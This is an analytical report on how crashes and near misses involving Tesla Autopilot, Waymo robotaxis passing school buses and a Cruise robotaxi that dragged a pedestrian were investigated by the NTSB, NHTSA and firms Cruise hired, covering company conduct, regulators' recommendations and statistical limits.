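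The board keeps its working groups closed to lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages, and generally to executives who have no technical knowledge to offer. Victims and their families cannot join either. Nobody from outside the board, including relatives and parties to the investigation, may address its members at the final meeting. But by then the company's engineers have spent months with the evidence and been able to correct mistakes and propose a cause, while families know only what the investigators choose to tell them or have published.

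That is an advantage for the company, although taking part does not protect an organisation from criticism. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB blamed the condition of the barrier on both state agencies that had served as parties to the investigation.

### How Tesla left the Mountain View inquiry

Tesla signed the party agreement but began commenting on the crash within days. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) describes the public exchanges that followed. On 27 March Tesla wrote that it had not yet retrieved the car's logs and blamed the damaged barrier for the severity of the crash. On 30 March it disclosed that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. An NTSB spokesman said the agency was unhappy that Tesla had released this information.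 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the NTSB was only an advisory body and that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately.

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Musk on 6 April. According to the letter the NTSB (2018) sent Musk six days later, Sumwalt explained the rules and warned that the board usually removes parties that break them. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay. On about 10 April Tesla issued another statement, saying the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Sumwalt called Musk again on 11 April to tell him that Tesla was no longer a party.

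Tesla said it left by choice. On 11 April it announced that it had withdrawn because it could not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year. The next day it accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety and of breaking its own rules by leaking incomplete information, and promised to complain to Congress. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt the board's plan to remove it. That would explain why both sides claimed the decision, but the NTSB's account is better documented because a dated letter describes both calls.

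Tesla had reason to complain about the delay, since the final report came 23 months after the crash. As a party to the investigation, it could not tell the public its own version first, but the party agreement did not stop it from making its cars safer during the investigation. Turpen, in *NTSB Gives Tesla Its Walking Papers*, quotes Sumwalt saying that nothing in the agreement prevents a company from acting swiftly against a threat to public safety. Uber changed its software while it was helping the NTSB investigate the Tempe crash.

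The log later showed why the NTSB wanted to prevent that. Autopilot had given Huang two visual alerts and one audible warning to keep his hands on the wheel, but none in the last 15 minutes of the drive. Readers of Tesla's April statement could have thought the car had warned him about the barrier. Tesla was right that he was probably distracted and that the damaged barrier made the crash worse, but none of the statements Fortune quotes mention that Autopilot had steered him towards the barrier.

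After Tesla was removed as a party, the NTSB could still issue subpoenas, and the company's legal department kept answering investigators' technical questions. The party rules are meant to let investigators work directly with engineers, without lawyers, so in this respect the removal made the arrangement worse. When the NTSB asked for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had no such analysis, although it had a large set of driving data it could have used to answer the question.

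The board also kept Tesla as a party to two other investigations, one of a crash in Culver City, California, and one of a battery fire. It would have struggled to conduct either without the company's expertise, and this dependence limits what it can achieve by threatening to remove a company from an investigation.

### Who should learn from a crash

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Jack Stilgoe, a researcher at University College London, uses the Williston crash to argue that manufacturers should not control what everyone else learns from their accidents. He defines "social learning" as the way society and its institutions make sense of something new. Tesla collects data from its customers' cars and uses it to improve its software. If the lessons stay within the company, he argues, the result is a "privatization of learning". He also cites the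 idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a technology fails.

The early response to Brown's death supports Stilgoe. In his essay *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), he recounts that the Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver and that NHTSA then pointed to Brown's inattention. He writes that only the NTSB appreciated what was new about the crash. The public learned that Autopilot was involved only when Tesla announced it about seven weeks later. Tesla then cooperated fully, but Stilgoe argues that investigators should not have to depend on a company's goodwill. He wants governments to make companies share crash data so that competitors and regulators can learn from it too.

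The practical objection to independent investigation is that outsiders cannot read the data. Robohub's *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* describes a hypothetical driverless car crash that police cannot investigate, and they have to let the manufacturer's team take over the scene. The manufacturer had a smaller role at Williston, where a Tesla engineer who had once been a crash investigator joined the NTSB's team to extract and interpret the data. No commercial tool could read Tesla's detailed logs. But many other manufacturers' cars did not keep such logs at all, so in one respect the NTSB was lucky that these cars were Teslas.

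This objection is a good reason for including the company's engineers in the investigation, but not for letting the company run it or choose who does, as Cruise did when it commissioned an inquiry into its 2023 crash in San Francisco. Companies also choose their data formats, but a regulator could require a common one. Outsiders could then establish for themselves when the automation was on, what it detected and when it braked.

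Even if companies had to share their data, investigators would find it harder to establish why a car failed than what it did. Tesla helped with the Williston investigation, but an NTSB staff member told the board that the data showed the car had not detected the truck and was "not sufficient to let us know why". Stilgoe points out that engineers may be unable to explain what a machine-learning system has done. Investigators would therefore still need help from the people who built the software. At Tempe, with help from Uber's staff, the NTSB could trace each change in how the software classified Elaine Herzberg. For Mountain View, it attributed the steering error to the limits of Tesla's vision software but gave no comparable account of what the software had computed.

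### What happened to the 2017 recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo) to restrict their driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for. It also asked them to find a better way to detect when a driver had stopped paying attention. It asked NHTSA to check that carmakers imposed the restrictions, and it called for standard crash data so that investigators would depend less on each manufacturer.

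The NTSB tracks every recommendation in a public database. A recommendation stays "open" until the board closes it. Until then, the board rates the recipient's latest response as acceptable or unacceptable, or records that it is still waiting for one. An "unacceptable" rating carries no penalty. The board can also close a recommendation as a failure. In 1999 it closed one that asked the Department of Transportation to test collision warnings on trucks, because the department had not acted and the industry had taken the lead. The table shows where the Williston recommendations stood when the NTSB adopted its Mountain View report in February 2020.

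| Request | Recipient | Response | Rating in February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the system to conditions it was designed for | Tesla and five other carmakers | The other five described steps they were taking. Tesla did not reply. | Unacceptable (Tesla) |
| Detect inattentive drivers better | The same six carmakers | Only Tesla did not reply officially, though it changed the timing of its alerts. | Unacceptable (Tesla) |
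| Check that carmakers restrict their systems | NHTSA | It had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. | Unacceptable since August 2018 |
| Define the crash data that investigators need | Department of Transportation | No reply | Unacceptable |
| Make new cars record that data, and carmakers report crashes and miles driven | NHTSA | It preferred voluntary standards until the industry agreed on what to record. | Unacceptable, previously acceptable |

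Tesla told the Mountain View investigators that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it, and that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. Tesla's manual and dashboard messages told drivers to stay attentive, and Huang knew that the system made mistakes at that junction. But the manual also said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, and the software did not enforce this. Autopilot allowed higher speeds on roads with a central divider than on roads without one, so the software could distinguish between types of road. Tesla chose to use this ability to limit speed but not to prevent drivers from turning the system on.

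The NTSB replied that Tesla had "created a system designed to fail" by assuming that drivers would always pay attention and know where to use it. It also wrote that the Delray Beach crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted on the 2017 request, and named the agency's inaction as a contributing factor. This caution is fair, because if Autopilot had been unavailable, the driver would have had to steer and would probably have been watching the road, but the truck would still have pulled out in front of him.

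Tesla's alerts are the clearest example of the limits of safety recommendations. Autopilot judged attention by detecting a slight turning force on the steering wheel, which does not show where the driver is looking. On a highway like Huang's, a driver could let go for three minutes before the first visual alert. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla shortened the delay to between 10 and 60 seconds in many situations, depending on speed. At 90 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds. International rules used in Europe required a visual warning after 15 seconds at most. Tesla told investigators that its European cars complied, which means it had already built the stricter version for the market where it was compulsory.

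NHTSA argued that it could deal with driver assistance through its power to act on defects. It had investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB objected that NHTSA had not measured how often drivers misused the system or whether the alerts kept them attentive. It called NHTSA's approach "misguided" for waiting until problems occurred. The Department of Transportation argued that early rules could stifle innovation. In its 2020 report, the NTSB repeated its earlier requests and also asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot again for defects, help develop standards for monitoring drivers, and then make those standards compulsory.

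### What NHTSA did later

In June 2021, NHTSA moved closer to the NTSB's position by issuing a standing order that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an ADS or driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The order met part of the 2017 request. It did not require companies to report how many miles their systems had driven, so the reports alone cannot show whether one system crashes more often than another. It also did not require cars to record any particular data. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of and report more crashes than a company that waits for customers to complain.

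In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new defect investigation into Autopilot after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The NTSB had already investigated one, in which a Tesla hit a fire engine in Culver City in January 2018. NHTSA's investigation led to a recall in December 2023 of about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on drivers' attention. After the update, drivers could still use Autopilot's steering on roads with cross-traffic.

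NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to be a factor. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and owners could turn off part of the remedy. By then it was examining the question the NTSB had asked it to consider four years earlier. But the emergency-vehicle crashes had prompted the first investigation, so it is hard to say how much the NTSB's recommendation contributed.

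The agency has amended the reporting order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that had been reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. Waymo was still filing reports under the order in October 2026, but NHTSA has to ask for the detailed logs separately.

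## Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026: investigating events in which nobody was hurt

NHTSA's reporting order covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report when its driverless car breaks a traffic law without hitting anything. When Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses in 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry because of a news story. None of the passings that school districts have counted injured anyone, but NHTSA still investigated them, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

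American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus showing these signals must stop and stay stopped.

### From Atlanta to a recall

The news story concerned a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo with no safety operator on board came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six such cases involving Atlanta school buses, going back to May.

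NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it highly likely that there had been other incidents. More soon emerged in Austin, where school buses have cameras that film cars passing the stop arm. A district police official quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* said that no bus driver had reported a Waymo doing this, and that the district checked its video only after the Atlanta case. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had found 12 passings when it wrote to Waymo on 29 October to demand a fix and $2,100 in unpaid fines.

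Waymo's engineers had found a fault that month, which the company described in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

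On 5 November Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reported a total of 19 passings, about 1.5 a week, five of them since that assurance. In one, the Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the update was not working. That was premature, because the last cars did not receive the update until 17 November and some of the five passings may have involved cars running the old software. But Waymo had given its assurance before all its cars had the update.

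The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel hours, and Waymo refused. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had paused service and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so none went to a workshop. In practice, the recall put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

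Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally, and Austin's total had reached 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB then opened its investigation and later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

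On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query. According to the agency's summary, the query is meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that followed it.

The NTSB published a preliminary report on 3 March 2026. By late November the board did not appear to have held a hearing or issued any recommendations. That pace is normal, but the board can move faster when it sees an urgent risk. After a school bus crash on Nameless Road, in the same county as Austin, it made urgent recommendations to Texas on seat belts while its investigation was still open.

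### The wrong answer on 12 January

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), focuses on one event. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes each way, a turning lane, and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended.

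A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus went past in the next lane. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed, bringing the number of vehicles that had passed the bus to six.

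This failure was different from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, then drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car calculated it was in the bus's way, so an update that stops cars from making way for school buses would not prevent this error. The preliminary report does not give a cause, and one incident cannot explain the others, but this one suggests one way Waymo's cars could have kept passing buses even if the update worked as designed.

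Investigators will want to examine the wording of the prompt. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could have been the answer to either. They will also want to know what the agent could see, for how long, and whether the passing cars made it look as if the bus had finished loading. Another question is whether a one-word answer from the agent in Michigan should have been enough for the car to proceed, when the software had enough evidence of a school bus to send the prompt.

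Five weeks before the Oltorf Street passing, NHTSA had already sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which began with questions about how remote assistance worked around stopped school buses and what criteria allowed a car to proceed. The agency can fine companies that don't answer up to $27,874 a day for each violation, but the answers are not always public. The public copy of Waymo's reply to a similar request, about a collision in Santa Monica, includes NHTSA's questions but not the company's answers. By contrast, the NTSB published the wording of the prompt and the agent's reply seven weeks after the Oltorf Street passing. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, soon reported that exchange alongside a Senate investigation into companies' use of remote operators.

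### What a count leaves out

The district counts 12 January as one more Waymo violation, but its tally leaves out the five other cars, which presumably had people at the wheel. If the aim is to protect children at that stop, moving the stop or enforcing the law better on that street might do more good than any change to Waymo's software. Austin's school district is a party to the NTSB investigation, so the board can consider these options with the district's help.

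A count also lumps together events with different causes. According to Waymo, the fault it corrected appeared only with the August software, which most of its cars did not have until mid-September. Atlanta's cases began in May, so at least some must have had another cause. The published numbers are hard to compare for other reasons as well:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
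| Austin's school district | Passings since the start of the school year, up to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin's school district | The same, up to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta's schools | Passings from May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Atlanta's schools | The same, up to late January 2026 | 9 |
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the software fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| NHTSA | All incidents identified in its first inquiry | Confidential |

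The second Atlanta figure comes from Education Week (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA had marked its total as confidential.

In Austin's figures up to January, most of the passings came before 17 November 2025, but most of NHTSA's incidents came after that date. The NHTSA incidents not in Austin's figures must therefore have come from other cities, later months, or events that no school district counted. NHTSA also used a broad definition, asking Waymo about any car that passed a bus preparing to load, even if the bus had only begun to extend its stop arm.

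Austin's numbers cannot show whether the correction helped. The total rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school after allowing for holidays. That is roughly one passing a week, compared with 1.5 before. But if the true rate had stayed at 1.5, there would still be five or fewer passings about a quarter of the time by chance. The number of Waymos in the city may also have changed. Finding out whether the correction worked requires examining why each later passing happened, which both agencies have now committed to doing.

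### How much 24 harmless passings can show

Waymo's first defence is that nobody has been hit. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said so when the NTSB opened its investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

The record is true, but it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose each illegal passing independently carries the same chance, p, of injuring someone. The chance of 24 passings without an injury is then (1 − p)²⁴. Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5%, which here is 11.7%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of harmless events, gives a similar 12.5%. So we can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of injury is below roughly 12% per passing, or one in eight.

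The real risk is probably far lower, but even a much lower risk would matter. If one passing in 100 injured somebody, there would still be a 79% chance of seeing 24 passings without an injury. But at Austin's autumn rate of 1.5 a week, a 36-week school year would bring 54 passings and a 42% chance of at least one injury in that school district alone. It would take about 300 harmless passings to show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1%, and few parents would want to wait for that many.

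The calculation also relies on generous assumptions. The passing in which a student was still in the road was more dangerous than one in which every child was already on board, so an average across the two is a poor measure of the risk in either.

Waymo told NHTSA that a car driving past a school bus still had all its sensors working and could still detect and avoid a child. This is a better argument than the absence of injuries, because a human who misses the flashing lights may well miss the child too. An illegal pass by a Waymo could therefore be less dangerous than one by a distracted driver, but the company has not published evidence showing how much less.

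Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also believes its November update made it better than human drivers around school buses. This may be right. Waymo has spoken of thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and a few dozen known violations would be a small fraction of those. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on Oltorf Street were not Waymos, though Austin also has far more ordinary cars.

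To test the claim, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have met and how often the cars failed to wait, as well as the same two figures for human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle. The cameras on Austin's buses could help with the human figures if someone counted the cars that stopped as well as those that did not.

Even if the comparison were convincing, the passings would still be worth investigating. Investigators examine near misses even at airlines with better records than their rivals, because they want to find problems that can be fixed. There was clearly such a problem on 12 January.

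### The case against investigating near misses

People in industrial safety have long held that harmless events can warn of serious ones. H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Reducing the 300 would also reduce the one only if they share causes, though many people took the ratio itself to mean that it would. For example, a factory can eliminate cut fingers without making its boiler less likely to explode.

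The automated driving cases are mixed evidence on whether investigating events without injuries helps prevent injuries. In the days before Walter Huang died at Mountain View, he corrected steering errors that apparently had the same cause as the fatal crash, but nobody examined the log that recorded them until after his death. But the one Waymo event in this section that hurt a child did not involve a stopped school bus, so an investigator who had spent the autumn studying every passing in Austin would have learned nothing about it.

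There are also too many near misses for the NTSB to investigate each one properly. Austin had 24 from one company in five months, and time that staff spend on a harmless passing leaves less for fatal crashes. The board chose to study one of the Austin events in depth and treat the others as a group. That seems sensible, but it depends on choosing a good event. If the board had picked a passing caused by the software fault, the public might have learned little from its preliminary report beyond what the recall had already disclosed.

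Near misses are also harder to define than collisions. People can usually agree that a collision happened because it leaves damage, but identifying a near miss requires a judgement about what might have followed. The NTSB's account of 12 January does not mention a child in the road, so Waymo could fairly call the event just a traffic violation. School bus law makes the judgement easier by setting a clear rule that a camera can check. Most dangerous behaviour on the road is not covered by such a rule, and one witness may see a near miss where another sees ordinary driving, as when a car cuts in too closely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives its inspectors a statutory definition of an incident.

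These objections are good reasons to be selective. A harmless event is worth a full investigation when it keeps happening, when it could easily have killed someone, and when the existing explanation no longer fits the facts. By January 2026 the school bus passings met all three conditions. They were also recorded on video, unlike most near misses.

### What the NTSB may investigate on the roads

In its guidance for parties, the NTSB says its task is to investigate every civil aviation accident but only "significant accidents" in other forms of transport. Under the U.S. Code, it investigates the highway accidents that "the Board selects". Until 2024 it had to select them "in cooperation with a State". An amendment replaced that phrase, and the board now investigates alongside any state inquiry. Both must coordinate so that each gets the information it needs in time.

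The board's regulations do not directly address road events that cause no damage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility of the NTSB* includes any transport accident that the board judges "involves problems of a recurring nature". The school bus passings fit that description well, except for the word "accident". The more specific highway rule, in FindLaw's copy, gives "collisions, crashes and explosions" as examples. In the 1997 Code of Federal Regulations, the recurring-problems rule used the term "accident/incident". The board dropped "incident" in a 2017 revision. NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) gave the revision's purpose as reorganising, clarifying and updating the rules, which does not suggest that the board intended to exclude harmless events.

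The board has gone ahead with the investigation, and Waymo is a party to it. Peña welcomed it as a chance to give the NTSB "transparent insights into our safety-first approach". According to Talk1370, the board is also reviewing reports that driverless cars in Austin went past lowered railway crossing arms and drove the wrong way on a university campus.

### Las Vegas, Santa Monica and the comparison with aviation

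The NTSB had investigated a minor collision involving an automated vehicle before. On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas, on its first day of carrying the public, stopped as a truck reversed into an alley. The truck kept moving, and its front tyre scraped the shuttle's bodywork. Nobody was injured, and the police ticketed the truck driver.

The board investigated this minor collision for 20 months and found more than the police had. It attributed the collision to the driver's reversing and to his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to leave him room. It also found that the attendant on board had not been in a position to take manual control in an emergency, because the operator kept the shuttle's handheld controller stored away. Another vehicle might later have approached a stopped shuttle at higher speed, and the attendant would have been equally unable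 to respond.

The collision in Santa Monica was more serious. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo had just dropped off its passenger outside an elementary school and turned, empty, into 24th Street when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight, and she fell. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations.

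The two agencies' accounts differ on whether the SUV was double-parked. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the collision, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB watched video from the car and from a school security camera. In its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of that car, behind an SUV that was also in the queue. Double-parking is against the rules, but children climb out of queuing cars outside a school every morning at drop-off time.

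The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so the Waymo's speed of 17 mph was legal. But a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before that point, and a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in under two seconds. Waymo said its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been driving more carefully before she came into view. Neither agency has published an answer yet.

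The Santa Monica collision also shows how differently the system treats an event once there is contact. Waymo told NHTSA about it the same day and filed the compulsory report five days later. Nobody was required to tell either agency about the first school bus passing in Atlanta in May 2025, and NHTSA did not open an inquiry until October.

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of certain incidents even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, and the board regularly investigates the worst of them. In February 2023, for example, a cargo plane landing in fog in Austin came within 200 feet of a passenger jet taking off from the same runway. Nobody was hurt, but the board ran a full investigation. It traced the event to a controller's mistaken assumption about when the jet would leave, and made recommendations to the aviation regulator.

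Aviation has an advantage in defining these events, because radar records how far apart two aircraft were. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB went through the records for that airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. According to its annual report, the NTSB judged the risk intolerable and made urgent recommendations within two months. The pattern had been in the data for years, but collecting near misses had not been enough, because nobody responsible for acting on them had looked for it.

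The NTSB still rarely investigates road events in which nobody was hurt. Most of its work on vehicle automation has followed deaths, including two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance, on which it reported in 2026. The shuttle and school bus cases suggest that it will investigate a minor event when the technology is new enough, but it decides case by case.

NHTSA can also act on a pattern without waiting for a crash, and more quickly. In July 2026 it wrote to every developer of driverless systems about cars that had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes, and summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month (NHTSA, 2026). It told them to fix the problem and left them to work out the cause.

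Investigations of near misses on roads could become routine only if investigators heard about the events. They heard about the ones in Austin because the school district had cameras on its buses and, after the Atlanta video, a reason to check the footage. A district without cameras might have had just as many passings without knowing it.

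## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023: regulators and a company-commissioned inquiry

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car ran over a pedestrian in central San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise before giving up on robotaxis in December 2024, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into GM Cruise self-driving vehicles over pedestrian risks* (2025).

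The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, and it appears not to have investigated this one. In January 2024 Cruise named the agencies it was cooperating with: two California regulators, NHTSA, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The list, reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), does not include the NTSB.

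Most of what the public knows about the crash therefore comes from two firms that Cruise hired, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with a state regulator on 25 January 2024.

### From the first impact to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

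The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, then threw her into the next lane. When she landed, the robotaxi was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point where it would hit her and travelling at 18.4 mph. It began braking a quarter of a second before impact, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. After the first impact, it lost track of her for moments at a time. It finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

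The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and set off again a twentieth of a second later. Exponent traced this second movement to how the software located the impact on the car. The software looked up the positions of the objects it had tracked just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car blocked its lidar's view of all but a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

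A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, the software was set to pull over in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop and moved the car forward.

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. Her body held the car back enough to make a wheel spin. The software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault and stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

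Exponent attributed the dragging to an error in where Cruise's software located the pedestrian. Classification, the main problem at Tempe, made no difference to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything smaller than a vehicle as a person.

### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped in time

In its summary, Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But later in the report, Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her completely if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so software that recognised the first collision as a danger would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking.

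Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, more than the 2.9 seconds available in total. Like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, this calculation underestimates what a driver could do. A driver who reacted to the first collision in two seconds would have had just enough distance to stop. Drivers who reacted more slowly would still have hit her, though less hard.

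Exponent said of the dragging that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### What Cruise asked the two firms to do

On 25 October 2023, the day after California suspended its driverless permits, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what the company had told officials and journalists about the crash. Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to its staff and records. They reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and reported to the boards of Cruise and GM after three months.

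Exponent's task was to find the technical cause. Its engineers inspected the car, reviewed the recorded data frame by frame and questioned the people who built the system. Exponent relied on information from Cruise and did not guarantee that it was complete.

Neither firm assessed whether Cruise's cars or its safety practices were good enough. Quinn Emanuel left that to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" from its scope. The contributing factors the NTSB found at Uber after the Tempe crash were in these same areas.

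The published copy of Exponent's report also has large gaps, which the lawyers said protect confidential business information. It leaves out the rules for how the car responded to different collisions, and most of the detailed analysis of what the software perceived before and during the dragging. Exponent reviewed Cruise's reasons for where it allowed a car to pull over, but the passage that follows is blank. Another developer deciding how its cars should behave after a crash would want to read that passage.

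Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that GM was also a client of the law firm, Quinn Emanuel. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but does not cover GM's internal discussions.

### What Cruise told officials

Quinn Emanuel found that a Cruise engineer had worked out what happened by 3:45 a.m. on 3 October and posted it in a company chat channel. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials began. In notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a senior company lawyer is recorded as calling the dragging the "biggest issue".

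Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and then answer questions. At the NHTSA meeting, the engineer's internet connection kept failing. According to at least two people there, he also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. An hour later, the same engineer had connection trouble in a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. DMV officials later said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which version he had played.

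That afternoon, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the full video without interruption. One asked whether the car was moving "with the woman underneath it", and Cruise confirmed that it was. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

Journalists saw a shorter video that omitted the dragging. Cruise told some of them that the car had stopped immediately after impact, and kept saying so for hours after senior staff knew the car had moved again. Reuters' *US agency, California gathering details of accident involving robot taxi and pedestrian* (2023) reported that the footage was consistent with the company's account, as the shorter video Reuters had seen was.

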